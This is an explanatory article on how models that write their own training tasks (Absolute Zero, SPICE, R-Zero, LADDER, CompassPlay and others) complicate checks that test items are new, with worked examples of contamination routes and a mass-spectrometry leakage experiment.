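# Testing Models That Write Their Own Training Tasks: How to Tell Whether a Test Item Is New

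## How models come to write their own training tasks

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. It first learns to do this during pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Later training stages use narrower material, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. People once wrote or collected nearly all of this material. Language models now produce a growing part of it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as having moved from a niche technique to a core component of training. In some methods, a model learns from tasks it wrote itself.

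Researchers want to measure how well a model does on problems that are new to it, and they have usually tried to confirm that test problems are new by searching the training data for them. This search is much harder when a model generates the data, and harder still when it does so during training.

### Benchmarks, held-out tests and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for grading the answers. GSM8K, for instance, contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 harder competition problems. A test item is one problem together with its answer or grading rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right.

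The score on those 500 problems is useful because it estimates p, the unknown rate at which the model would succeed on other problems of the same kind. If evaluators draw n items at random from all such problems, independently of what the model trained on, the expected score equals p, and the typical error from random sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 500, that error is about 1.8 percentage points.

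The whole argument depends on the condition about the draw. A test is held out if it meets this condition, which means developers don't use its items in training or in any choice they make during training, including when to stop and which version of the model to release.

Contamination is any route by which information about test items enters training and raises the score on them. Suppose a model solves new problems at a rate p and leaked items at a higher rate q. If a share c of the test items has leaked, the model's expected score is (1 − c)p + cq. With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and q = 0.95, the expected score is 59%, compared with a true rate of 50% on new problems. Adding more items from the same source reduces the random error but not the nine-point bias.

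Test items most familiarly get into training data by being copied. Someone posts a benchmark on a website, a crawler collects the page, and it ends up in the pretraining text. Developers can search that text for the test items and delete the matches before training begins.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Most self-written tasks serve reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLVR needs only tasks and their correct answers. The model writes its own reasoning and a final answer. A program compares that answer with the correct one and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method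 because a program can check answers by comparing numbers or running code.

A common version of the algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and judges each attempt against the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt's weight as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 8 succeed or fail, every reward equals the mean, so there is nothing to reinforce.

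A task teaches a model something only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As the model improves, fewer problems in a fixed set meet this condition. Expert-written problems are also expensive, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that people can keep supplying them at the required scale. Developers have looked for other sources, and *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) lists verified collections, tasks from hand-designed environments, tasks mined from internet text, and problems written by a stronger "teacher" model. Another option is a self-generated curriculum, which is a set of training tasks that a model writes or selects for itself, usually ones it can almost solve.

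### The Absolute Zero Reasoner, step by step

Zhao and colleagues built one of the best-known examples, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They started from a pretrained model, which in the main experiments was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and had it act as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which tries to solve them.

Every task is built around a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The proposer receives a few earlier tasks from a store and an instruction to write something different. At the start, the store holds a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The untrained proposer fills the store with its own tasks before training begins.

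For example, the proposer might write a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and choose the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. A code executor, which is ordinary software for running programs, discards the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package from a list of unsafe ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output, 20, as the correct answer, so neither a person nor the model has to supply one.

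The system then hides one part of the task from the solver. There are three variants:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and must predict the output, 20.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and must find an input. Any input that yields 20 counts, so [4, 2] is as good as the original.
- In induction, it sees several input–output pairs and a short description, and must write a program that also fits pairs it has not seen. For this variant the proposer takes a program from the store and writes new inputs and the description.

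The solver attempts the task several times, and each correct answer earns it a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts that succeed. Writing s for that share:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise reward = 1 − s

With eight attempts, the formula gives these values:

| Successes out of 8 | Success rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
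| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver completes once in eight tries, and no reward for a task it fails all eight times. This differs slightly from their description, which says that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. Training with this formula pushes the proposer toward tasks that the solver can only just do. Proposals that break the required format incur a penalty.

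Finally, the algorithm uses the rewards from both roles to update the model. The two roles share one set of parameters, so a slightly different model proposes the next task. Every valid task also goes into the store, whatever its reward, and may serve as an example for later proposals. The loop can repeat for as long as the developers pay for computing time.

According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), methods that train a task generator by reinforcement learning usually run the solver on every candidate task to compute the reward. Because this takes a lot of compute, the paper replaces those runs with a probe, a small predictor that estimates a task's training value from the generator's internal activity.

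### From rewriting text to full self-play

Self-written training data takes several forms, which differ in how much the model decides.

In the simplest case, a model rewrites text that people wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes WRAP, a method in which a model paraphrases web pages as encyclopedia-style articles or as questions with answers, changing the wording but keeping roughly the same content. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. *Golden Goose* (2026) applies rewriting to reinforcement learning, converting internet text that contains reasoning but no checkable answer into tasks that a program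 can grade.

A model has more freedom when it extends seed examples, which are existing problems it is given to start from. Self-Instruct, an early method that Yang, Xerri and colleagues also cover, grew 175 seed tasks into more than 52,000 instructions. Newer versions choose seeds based on what the solver cannot yet do. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes a simpler, related problem for each one the solver has so far failed to solve, and the proof checker Lean verifies the solutions. People still choose the starting set of problems.

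Developers can also replace seed problems with lists of topics and attributes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, produced 259 million programming tasks by combining programming concepts with independently varied features of the prompt. About 66 billion distinct combinations were possible. Synthetic text makes up about 10 trillion of the family's training tokens. The largest model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and four smaller ones on 22 trillion. *K2-Horizon* did not verify most of the synthetic text. It did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code.

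In the next systems on the scale, the model invents the question and a document supplies the facts. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) have one model play two roles. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question with an answer from the passage, and the Reasoner must answer it without seeing the passage. They used documents for two reasons. First, when a model writes both questions and answers from memory, its factual errors accumulate from round to round. Second, when the proposer and solver know exactly the same things, the proposer struggles to challenge the solver, so the questions become simple and repetitive.

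Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, the Challenger's reward peaks when the Reasoner succeeds half the time and falls off equally on both sides. With eight attempts, four successes earn the full reward of 1, and two or six earn about 0.82. The Absolute Zero formula would give 0.75 for two successes and only 0.25 for six. Yang, Fu and colleagues treat the symmetrical shape as typical of self-play and count Absolute Zero as an example, but its published formula is not symmetrical. The difference affects which tasks a model ends up practising, because the Absolute Zero formula favours tasks at the limit of the model's ability, while the Challenger's reward favours tasks of medium difficulty.

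Full self-play removes the documents as well. In R-Zero, a challenger model writes questions and a solver answers each of them many times. No one knows the correct answer, so R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenger's reward, which is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree and includes a penalty for repetition. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reduced the outside input to one prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. If the majority answer is wrong, the solver learns the error.

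Several 2026 systems build on this design:

- DiagEvo, by Wei and colleagues, keeps a record of the solver's recurring mistakes and directs new questions at them. A separate language model does the diagnosis.
- Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, extend self-play to open-ended requests that have no single correct answer. Their proposer writes a question and a hint, and its reward grows with the amount by which the hint changes the other model's view of its own unaided response.
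- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents. Its proposer writes questions that take several steps to answer, with the help of an external search engine.
- *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its task would move the solver in the same direction as training on a reference set. In the coding experiments, that set consists of outside problems with known solutions, which the proposer never sees.

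CompassPlay is hard to place on the scale because the model writes every task itself, but a human-made problem set guides the whole curriculum. None of the problems in that set appear in a prompt.

### How common each form is

The available surveys show which forms researchers work on, but not which ones developers use most. Yang, Xerri and colleagues sort 30 representative methods for generating synthetic data into three groups. Fifteen prompt a model to write from instructions or seeds, ten, including R-Zero, rely on interaction between models or roles, and five transform existing text. In a survey of reasoning models, Yang, Fu and colleagues list 14 representative methods that generate tasks within a fixed environment. Eight of those set a role that poses problems against a role that solves them.

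The methods rank differently by volume of data. Rewriting is the smallest group in the first survey, but it produced about four fifths of the synthetic tokens for Trinity Large. Full self-play has many papers but, so far, much less publicly known use. Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all trained models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion. Frontier laboratories may use self-play more than this suggests, since they publish little about their training data.

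### A training set that does not exist beforehand

Contamination checks depend as much on when tasks are generated as on what form they take. According to Chen and colleagues, developers of large models have typically generated synthetic data before training and then treated it as a fixed dataset. K2-Horizon's 259 million programming tasks are an example. Searching them for test items is a big job, but because the tasks already exist, a developer can remove one before the model learns from it.

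In self-play, the model's training questions are written during training, so a developer can't search them beforehand. Liu and colleagues ran SPICE for 640 rounds with 128 documents each, which allows for up to 81,920 questions. Each question depended on the state of the model at that point, so a second run would produce different ones. A developer could search the 20,000 source documents in advance, then either save the questions and search the log later or filter every batch as it appears. Searching the log finds a leaked item only after the model has trained on it. A filter has to work without supervision and at the speed of training, and it catches only the kinds of resemblance it was programmed to detect.

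The proposer's earlier training is a further problem. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this by giving both of their models random initial parameters. One model writes small programs, the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs output, and neither trains on natural text, images or sound. Even so, the researchers had to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they did so by checking which values gave the best predictions on samples of web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this "introduces limited leakage through hyperparameter selection".

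The other self-play systems described here begin with a pretrained model. The "zero" in Absolute Zero means only that people supply no curated problems after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on benchmarks including HumanEval and MATH-500, whose problems had been public since 2021, about three years before the release of Qwen2.5. If the pretraining text contained some of those problems, the proposer could draw on them when it wrote its first task.

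## What it means for a test item to be new

A proposer that draws on a remembered benchmark problem may change the story or the numbers, or keep only the solution method. Whether the test item is still new after the model trains on such a task depends on what "new" means, and the word has at least five useful senses. In all of them, an item is new relative to a particular model's training, so the same item can be new to one model and old to another.

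### Five senses of "new"

An example test item is "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 12 × 8 − 70 = 26. The table lists the senses of "new" from weakest to strongest, and each row allows less in the training data than the row above it.

| Sense | Closest material that training may still contain | What a correct answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Twelve trays of eight rolls come out of a baker's oven. Customers buy 70. How many remain?" | The model is not just completing a memorised text. |
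| New problem | "A baker makes 15 trays of 6 rolls and sells 40 rolls. How many are left?" | The model can apply a practised procedure to other numbers. |
| New template | "What do 12 tickets at $8 cost?" and "Ana has 96 beads and gives away 70. How many are left?" | The model can combine familiar steps in a way it has not practised. |
| New task family | Bare sums such as 12 × 8 − 70, and stories without arithmetic | The model can carry a skill over to a different kind of task. |
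| New required skill | Addition and subtraction, but no multiplication | The model can work out or acquire a skill that its training did not supply. |

A test item has new wording if training contained no exact duplicate of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as a training example that contains the item word for word, apart from formatting. The model may still have practised the same problem, because an old problem can easily enter training in different words when a developer has a model rephrase trillions of tokens of web text, as for Trinity Large.

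A new problem has no semantic duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training example that looks different from the test item but shares its underlying logic, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. More general problems that the same method solves also count as semantic duplicates. The boundary between problems and templates is unclear, because a model that multiplies reliably may need only the 15-tray problem to learn how to do the 12-tray one. The table lists these two as different problems because a model that has only memorised the answer to one will get the other wrong.

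A test item has a new template when the model has seen its steps before, but not in that arrangement. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test tasks. The paper points out that if the training tasks showed the test procedure directly, improvement might come from reusing a template. If training and test were unrelated, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent can't learn, so a stronger kind of newness doesn't always make a better test.

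A task family is a broad kind of task, such as arithmetic word problems, and format is part of what defines it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models trained before and after November 2023 on ARC Challenge, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. In the usual format, the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models did no better in this format than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the prompt instead listed the options and the model had to pick one, the newer models did much better than the older ones. The questions were the same, so the newer models had probably had more practice at multiple choice.

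The baker problem requires no new skill from any current large language model, because web text is full of multiplication. To require one, an item would have to introduce something unfamiliar, such as an invented arithmetic operation that the question defines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. To measure that, an evaluator must also know how much relevant knowledge and experience the system started with.

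### Why a score needs new items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and describe each as a combination of a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The items are only a sample of the problems that could represent the phenomenon. The case for new items can be set out in four premises:

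1. Evaluators use a score as evidence about problems outside the test.
2. A score is evidence of a general ability only if a model without that ability would probably have done worse.
3. A model can learn to answer an item by practising on it or on its equivalents, without becoming able to solve other problems.
4. After such practice, success is likely whether or not the model has the general ability.

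It follows that a score is evidence of general ability only if practice on the items or their equivalents did not secure the success.

With people, evaluators can often take the second premise for granted. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. That inference doesn't hold for a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet supports the third premise by noting that unlimited training data lets developers reach any level of skill, which hides how well the system generalizes. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates mostly helped on the same benchmark and not on related ones, though one coding benchmark was an exception.

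Some invented numbers illustrate the fourth premise. Suppose a model with the general ability solves an item 90% of the time, while a model without it succeeds 10% of the time if the item is new and 85% of the time if it has practised the item. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a model has the ability should become 90% confident after seeing it solve a new item, but only about 51% confident after seeing it solve a practised one.

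Which training tasks count as equivalent to a test item has to depend on the claim being tested. Counting every task that helps would mean no score could be evidence of ability, because all learning relies on practice with something similar. Suppose the claim is that a model can solve problems of the form a × b − c. Practice on that template with other numbers is then harmless, and the item only needs to be a new problem. The same practice would undermine a claim about multi-step reasoning in general, so testing that claim requires at least a new template.

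New items also have to be representative. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so even a model's score on entirely new AIME problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### When practice is the goal

Developers may reasonably try to train models on every common task. A company that wants a model to check invoices has no reason to mind that the model has practised on millions of them. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a fundamental objection to their own project, since language models may be useful even if most of their generalization is shallow, extending to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when the task is the end goal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training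 on the test data as malpractice, but not training on the test task, which uses knowledge of what a benchmark requires.

The objection is right about what developers may do, but such practice changes what a high score shows. The score then shows that the model can do the tasks its developers prepared it for, but not how well it will do on tasks that nobody foresaw. Suppose practised tasks make up 90% of user requests, and the model succeeds on 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 89.5%. If users' needs change and practised tasks fall to 60% of requests, the rate drops to 73%, while a benchmark of practised tasks still shows 95%.

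Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers who follow this strategy should state that they have departed from the usual assumption that training and test data are separate. They add that even perfect interpolation (filling the gaps between practised examples) may not be as good in practice as an ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

Practice can also distort comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At equal pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which suggests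 that most of the newer models' advantage came from earlier practice. Equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the items less new, and the adjusted score measures how well a model does after training for the task.

### Practising on variants of the test problem

The definitions are hardest to apply when training starts only after the system receives the test question. The model then practises on variants of the problem it has to solve, but never sees the answer.

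In the basic method of *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model writes easier variants of a hard integral, then variants of those, and trains on them by reinforcement learning. A program checks each proposed solution by numerical integration around five random points. Simonds and Yoshiyama generated 9,000 variants from the 2010–2024 qualifying exams of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on the 20-question 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%. None of the 2025 questions appeared among the variants.

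They then applied test-time reinforcement learning to each exam question that the model still got wrong:

1. The model wrote about 800 variants of that question.
2. It trained on them for 100 steps.
3. The researchers counted the question as solved if the model produced a correct solution at any point.
4. The model returned to its earlier parameters before the next question.

The score rose to 90%, and it could not have fallen because the model did not retake questions it had already answered correctly. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is also generous, since a model with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But repetition does not explain the whole gain, because test-time training solved more questions than the same model did with 100 attempts per question and no further training.

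A variant can be mathematically equivalent to its original. One of Simonds and Yoshiyama's examples starts from ∫(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx and reaches ∫1/(x² + 1) dx two levels down. Because x⁴ + 2x² + 1 = (x² + 1)², the two integrands are the same function, and both integrals equal arctan x plus a constant. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the researchers compared 5,000 training variants with their test set and found only 5 exact matches, but this check would miss equivalent integrals written differently, like the two above.

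*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) selects existing problems instead of writing variants. Its test-time curriculum draws on a pool of about 265,000 tasks with checkable answers. The model represents each task as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the method picks the tasks that most reduce a measure of uncertainty about the test questions. For one question and one chosen task with similarity s, the uncertainty falls from 1 to 1 − s²/(1 + λ), where λ was 0.1 in the experiments. A task with s = 0.9 lowers it to 0.26, and one with s = 0.5 only to 0.77. Adding a copy of the closer task lowers it only from 0.26 to 0.23, so the method favours tasks that are close to the target but different from one another.

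The researchers usually built one curriculum for a whole benchmark and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on randomly chosen tasks. These are the results, in percent, for the model Qwen3-8B on two years of AIME and on CodeElo, a programming benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before training | 1,000 random tasks | 1,000 selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
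| CodeElo | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |

Training on random tasks produced most of the improvement, and selection added between 3 and 9 points. The gain was specialised, as the trained models did badly on tasks unrelated to their targets. Hübotter and colleagues first removed mathematics and coding tasks that shared a run of 32 tokens with a test item or closely resembled its text, but they did not filter the general reasoning questions in the pool. The selection step favours tasks closest in meaning to the test, so it would probably pick any semantic duplicate still in the pool. The researchers also measured test accuracy throughout training and reported the highest smoothed value. The test was therefore not fully held out, because its answers helped determine which score was reported, although the model never saw them.

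The Harmonic Team (2025), in *Aristotle*, used test-time training in a system that writes proofs for the checker Lean. The system attempts a problem along with many lemmas, which are smaller statements that might help prove it. If it fails to solve the problem, the model retrains on records of those attempts and tries again. Aristotle proved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The team observed that test-time training solved difficult problems that the base model could not with the same search budget, but did not report how much it contributed to the Olympiad result. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a similar approach in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which generates and learns from millions of variants of its most difficult problems.

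### Solving a problem and predicting the next one

An Integration Bee question may be a new problem for the model before test-time training but new only in wording afterwards, because the model has then trained on variants of it. Whether to call the question new depends on whether the evaluator is testing the model before this training or the whole procedure of writing variants, training on them and answering.

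Even if the answer is hidden, the final score does not measure the original model, because the model can learn from the question what to practise. In *LADDER*, the 73% estimates how often the model solves such questions directly. The 90% estimates how often the procedure finds a solution at some point, given the question, a numerical checker and enough computing time for a second round of practice. The 90% can be a fair estimate for the next exam if the same resources are available. With only 20 questions, the random error on that score is about 6.7 percentage points. Simonds and Yoshiyama caution against a strict comparison with OpenAI's o1, which scored 80% without a numerical checker.

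A curriculum built for a whole benchmark supports a narrower claim, about performance on a set known in advance, because the system sees all the questions before it answers any of them. To estimate performance on further questions, an evaluator could build the curriculum from half the benchmark and test on the other half. The evaluator could also build a separate curriculum for each question, as Hübotter and colleagues did with the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The separate curricula did better than the shared one, so the method does not depend on seeing the questions together.

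These distinctions matter little to someone who just wants a particular problem solved. A proof that Lean accepts is correct however much the system practised. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim "to solve this very problem rather than generalize to other problems". They train a model on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts at each, and keep the best of the 25,600 solutions, so it doesn't matter if the average attempt is poor. For Erdős's minimum overlap problem, an open question in mathematics, the method lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

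To predict whether a method will succeed on the next problem, we need to count its failures as well as its successes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, and their method beat the previous best result on almost all of them. But they chose fields where they could compare their results with those of human experts and earlier AI systems, and problems whose solutions can be scored on a continuous scale. The success rate may be quite different for open problems without such a score.

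## How test information reaches tasks that a model writes

To predict how well a model will do on new problems, evaluators need test items that did not influence its practice. When a model writes its own tasks, a test item can influence those tasks even if nobody copies it into the training data. A task generator's output depends on its parameters, the examples or documents in its prompt, its instructions, and the reward or filter that decides which tasks count. If none of these carries information about which items are in the test, the tasks can't either. Some tasks may still resemble test items by chance, but they will resemble other problems of the same kind just as often, so the score remains a fair estimate of performance on new problems.

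Test information can enter through each of these inputs, so there are four routes. The table uses the baker problem (12 trays of 8 rolls, with 70 rolls sold) as the test item.

| Route | What carries the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The generator's parameters | The generator saw the problem in pretraining and writes it again with a potter, 12 shelves and 8 bowls on each. |
| Source material | Seed examples or documents | A web page in the prompt quotes the problem, and the generator bases a task on it. |
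| Selection | The reward or filter | The generator writes many tasks, and the developer keeps those that most help the solver with the baker problem. |
| Targeting | The instructions | The developer shows the generator the problem and asks for an easier one, such as how many rolls 12 trays of 8 hold. |

The routes can combine. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a proposer that memorized a benchmark problem during pretraining could write a version of it. That version would go into the store of valid tasks and serve as an example for later tasks.

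### Memory and source material

A generator that has memorized a test item can repeat or vary it, even if its developers never open the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some pretrained models, when given a few items from a benchmark, write out others. Self-play prompts usually don't include benchmark items, so this finding doesn't show how often a proposer repeats test items in ordinary use. Variations are harder to spot than repetitions. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) argues that a generator can imitate a benchmark's concepts without sharing its wording, and that the effect can build up as new models train on the output of older ones.

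Test information can also come from what the generator reads. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into equations and code. They give their proposer several reference problems from a store each time it writes a new one, and vary the selection to keep the tasks diverse. If a test item got into such a store, it could shape many tasks.

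Source material is usually easier to inspect than a model's memory. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) turned text datasets into synthetic speech and searched the original text, rather than the audio, for test questions. It counted any shared run of 6 to 13 tokens as a match.

### A chemistry experiment that separates the two

In most training data, nobody can tell whether test information came from the generator's memory or from its source material. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules by tandem mass spectrometry, in which an instrument breaks a molecule into charged fragments and records each fragment's mass and signal strength. Chemists try to work out the molecule's structure from the resulting spectrum.

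The generator in the experiment is GLACIER, a model that simulates the spectrum of a given molecule. The learner is MIST, which predicts structural features from a spectrum and then picks a molecule from a list of candidates that all have the right chemical formula. Its accuracy is the share of test spectra for which its first choice is correct. GLACIER isn't a language model, but test information can reach its simulated spectra by the same two routes, through its parameters, which can hold information about real test spectra, and through its source material, which is the list of molecules to simulate.

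The experiment had four steps:

1. Liu and colleagues trained one version of GLACIER on the benchmark's training data only, and another on the training, validation and test data together.
2. Each version simulated 20 spectra for each of about 3.9 million molecules, none of them in the test.
3. Each version also simulated 20 spectra for each of 2,998 test molecules. With and without these additions, the two versions gave four sets of simulated data.
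4. The researchers trained one copy of MIST on each set, mixed with the same 194,119 real training spectra, for the same number of steps.

No copy of MIST trained on a real test spectrum. The table shows their accuracy on the test.

| Training data for the simulator | No test molecules simulated | Test molecules simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 40.31% | 43.16% |
| Training, validation and test data | 43.42% | 47.01% |

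Simulating the test molecules raised accuracy by 2.85 percentage points, even though the simulator had not been trained on their real spectra. Training the simulator on test data but using it only on molecules outside the test raised accuracy by 3.11 points. Doing both raised accuracy by 6.70 points, 0.74 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each setting had only one training run, so this difference is too small to show that the two routes reinforce each other.

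The comparison between simulators isolates the effect of test data a little less well than the comparison between sets of molecules, because the second simulator also trained on validation spectra and on spectra for which the researchers had to estimate one of the instrument's settings. Some of the 3.11 points may therefore come from training on more data in general rather than from the test data.

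Searching the simulated data for test molecules would reveal the leak behind the 43.16%, but not the one behind the 43.42%. The data behind the 43.42% contain no test molecules, but what the simulator learned from the test still reaches MIST through the simulated spectra of other molecules. To find that leak, an evaluator would have to know what the simulator trained on.

The simulated spectra of test molecules made up less than 0.08% of the simulated data, so a small share of leaked data can have a measurable effect. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched rephrased web text for 10-grams from a set of benchmarks. In the worst combination of prompt and generator, it flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%) and called this negligible. A low percentage isn't enough to show that, because the effect on a score depends mainly on how many test items the leaked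 documents cover. In the chemistry experiment, the leaked spectra covered essentially the whole test. In the web-text audit, the highest contamination rate for any generator family was only 1.35 times the lowest. This suggests that most of the shared wording did not come from what particular generators had memorized, though a search for shared wording would miss reworded items.

Similar leaks occur outside controlled experiments. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRIGID*, found that a public dataset of simulated spectra contained 10.37% of the MassSpecGym test set and 14.90% of the test set of another benchmark, NPLIB1. They said the models used to simulate the spectra had probably also been trained on data containing the test molecules. They left a competing method out of their comparison because it had been pretrained on this dataset.

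### Choosing training molecules by their likeness to the test

FRIGID later turned out to have a subtler problem. The system works out a molecule's structure from its spectrum without a list of candidates, which is much harder than choosing from one. Bohde and colleagues removed the exact test molecules from the data for its structure generator. They first reported that FRIGID's top answer was correct for 18.29% of the MassSpecGym test spectra.

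FRIGID also uses a version of MIST to read the spectra. According to Liu and colleagues, whose paper shares five authors with *FRIGID*, that version had trained on simulated spectra of molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database. These molecules had been chosen because they closely resembled the test molecules, so the test set determined what MIST trained on, even though none of the molecules was an exact match. FRIGID's accuracy was 9.05% in a revised evaluation with a different version of MIST.

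The selection rule was not the only thing that changed between the two results:

- The new version of MIST was a separately trained model.
- Its simulated spectra came from GLACIER instead of an older simulator, ICEBERG.
- The simulations covered the benchmark's official pool of about 4 million molecules instead of the PubChem selection.
- The number of test spectra rose from 17,082 to 17,556, because the earlier evaluation had left out 474 spectra of molecules containing elements that MIST did not support.

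The added spectra explain little of the fall. Even if FRIGID had failed on all 474 of them, its original accuracy would have dropped only from 18.29% to 17.80%. The rest of the difference comes from the new version of MIST, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of it is due to the old selection rule.

In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026) tested FRIGID on 50 molecules with an extensive scientific literature and 50 with none. It identified 24% of the well-documented molecules and 6% of the others. The well-documented molecules also had closer relatives in the simulated PubChem data, with a median similarity to the closest relative of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for the undocumented ones. Asher and colleagues suggest this greater similarity as one explanation for the gap, but don't regard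 it as direct leakage, since the simulator had trained only on the benchmark's training data.

Liu and colleagues varied only the similarity between training and test molecules to test a model that turns predicted structural features into a molecule. When they trained it on 2.5 million known molecules, including the whole test set, its accuracy was 8.26%. Accuracy fell to 7.95% without the exact test molecules, and to 6.41% without any molecule that had a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. Close relatives therefore contributed more than exact copies. With 50 million training molecules, accuracy was 9.56%, 9.50% and 8.99%, the same pattern but weaker.

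### Rewarding tasks that help with reference problems

Some self-play methods deliberately use outside problems to decide which tasks are worth practising. The coding version of *CompassPlay* does this with gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the model's error, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.

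For each proposed task, CompassPlay computes the gradient g of the solver's error on a verified solution. It also computes g_ref, the average gradient on a set of reference problems with known solutions. A small training step of size η on the proposed task lowers the error on the reference problems by about η(g · g_ref). The proposer's reward depends only on how well the two directions agree:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

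A reward of 1 means that practising the task would move the solver in the same direction as practising the reference problems, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. For g = (3, 4) and g_ref = (1, 0), the reward is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling g leaves the reward unchanged, so a large gradient alone does not raise a task's reward. Tasks that the solver always or never solves receive a fixed penalty.

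The reference set consisted of 32 problems from the training portion of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and stayed the same throughout training. The reported tests were three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks. They shared no problems with the reference set, though one of them, MATH-500, also comes from MATH.

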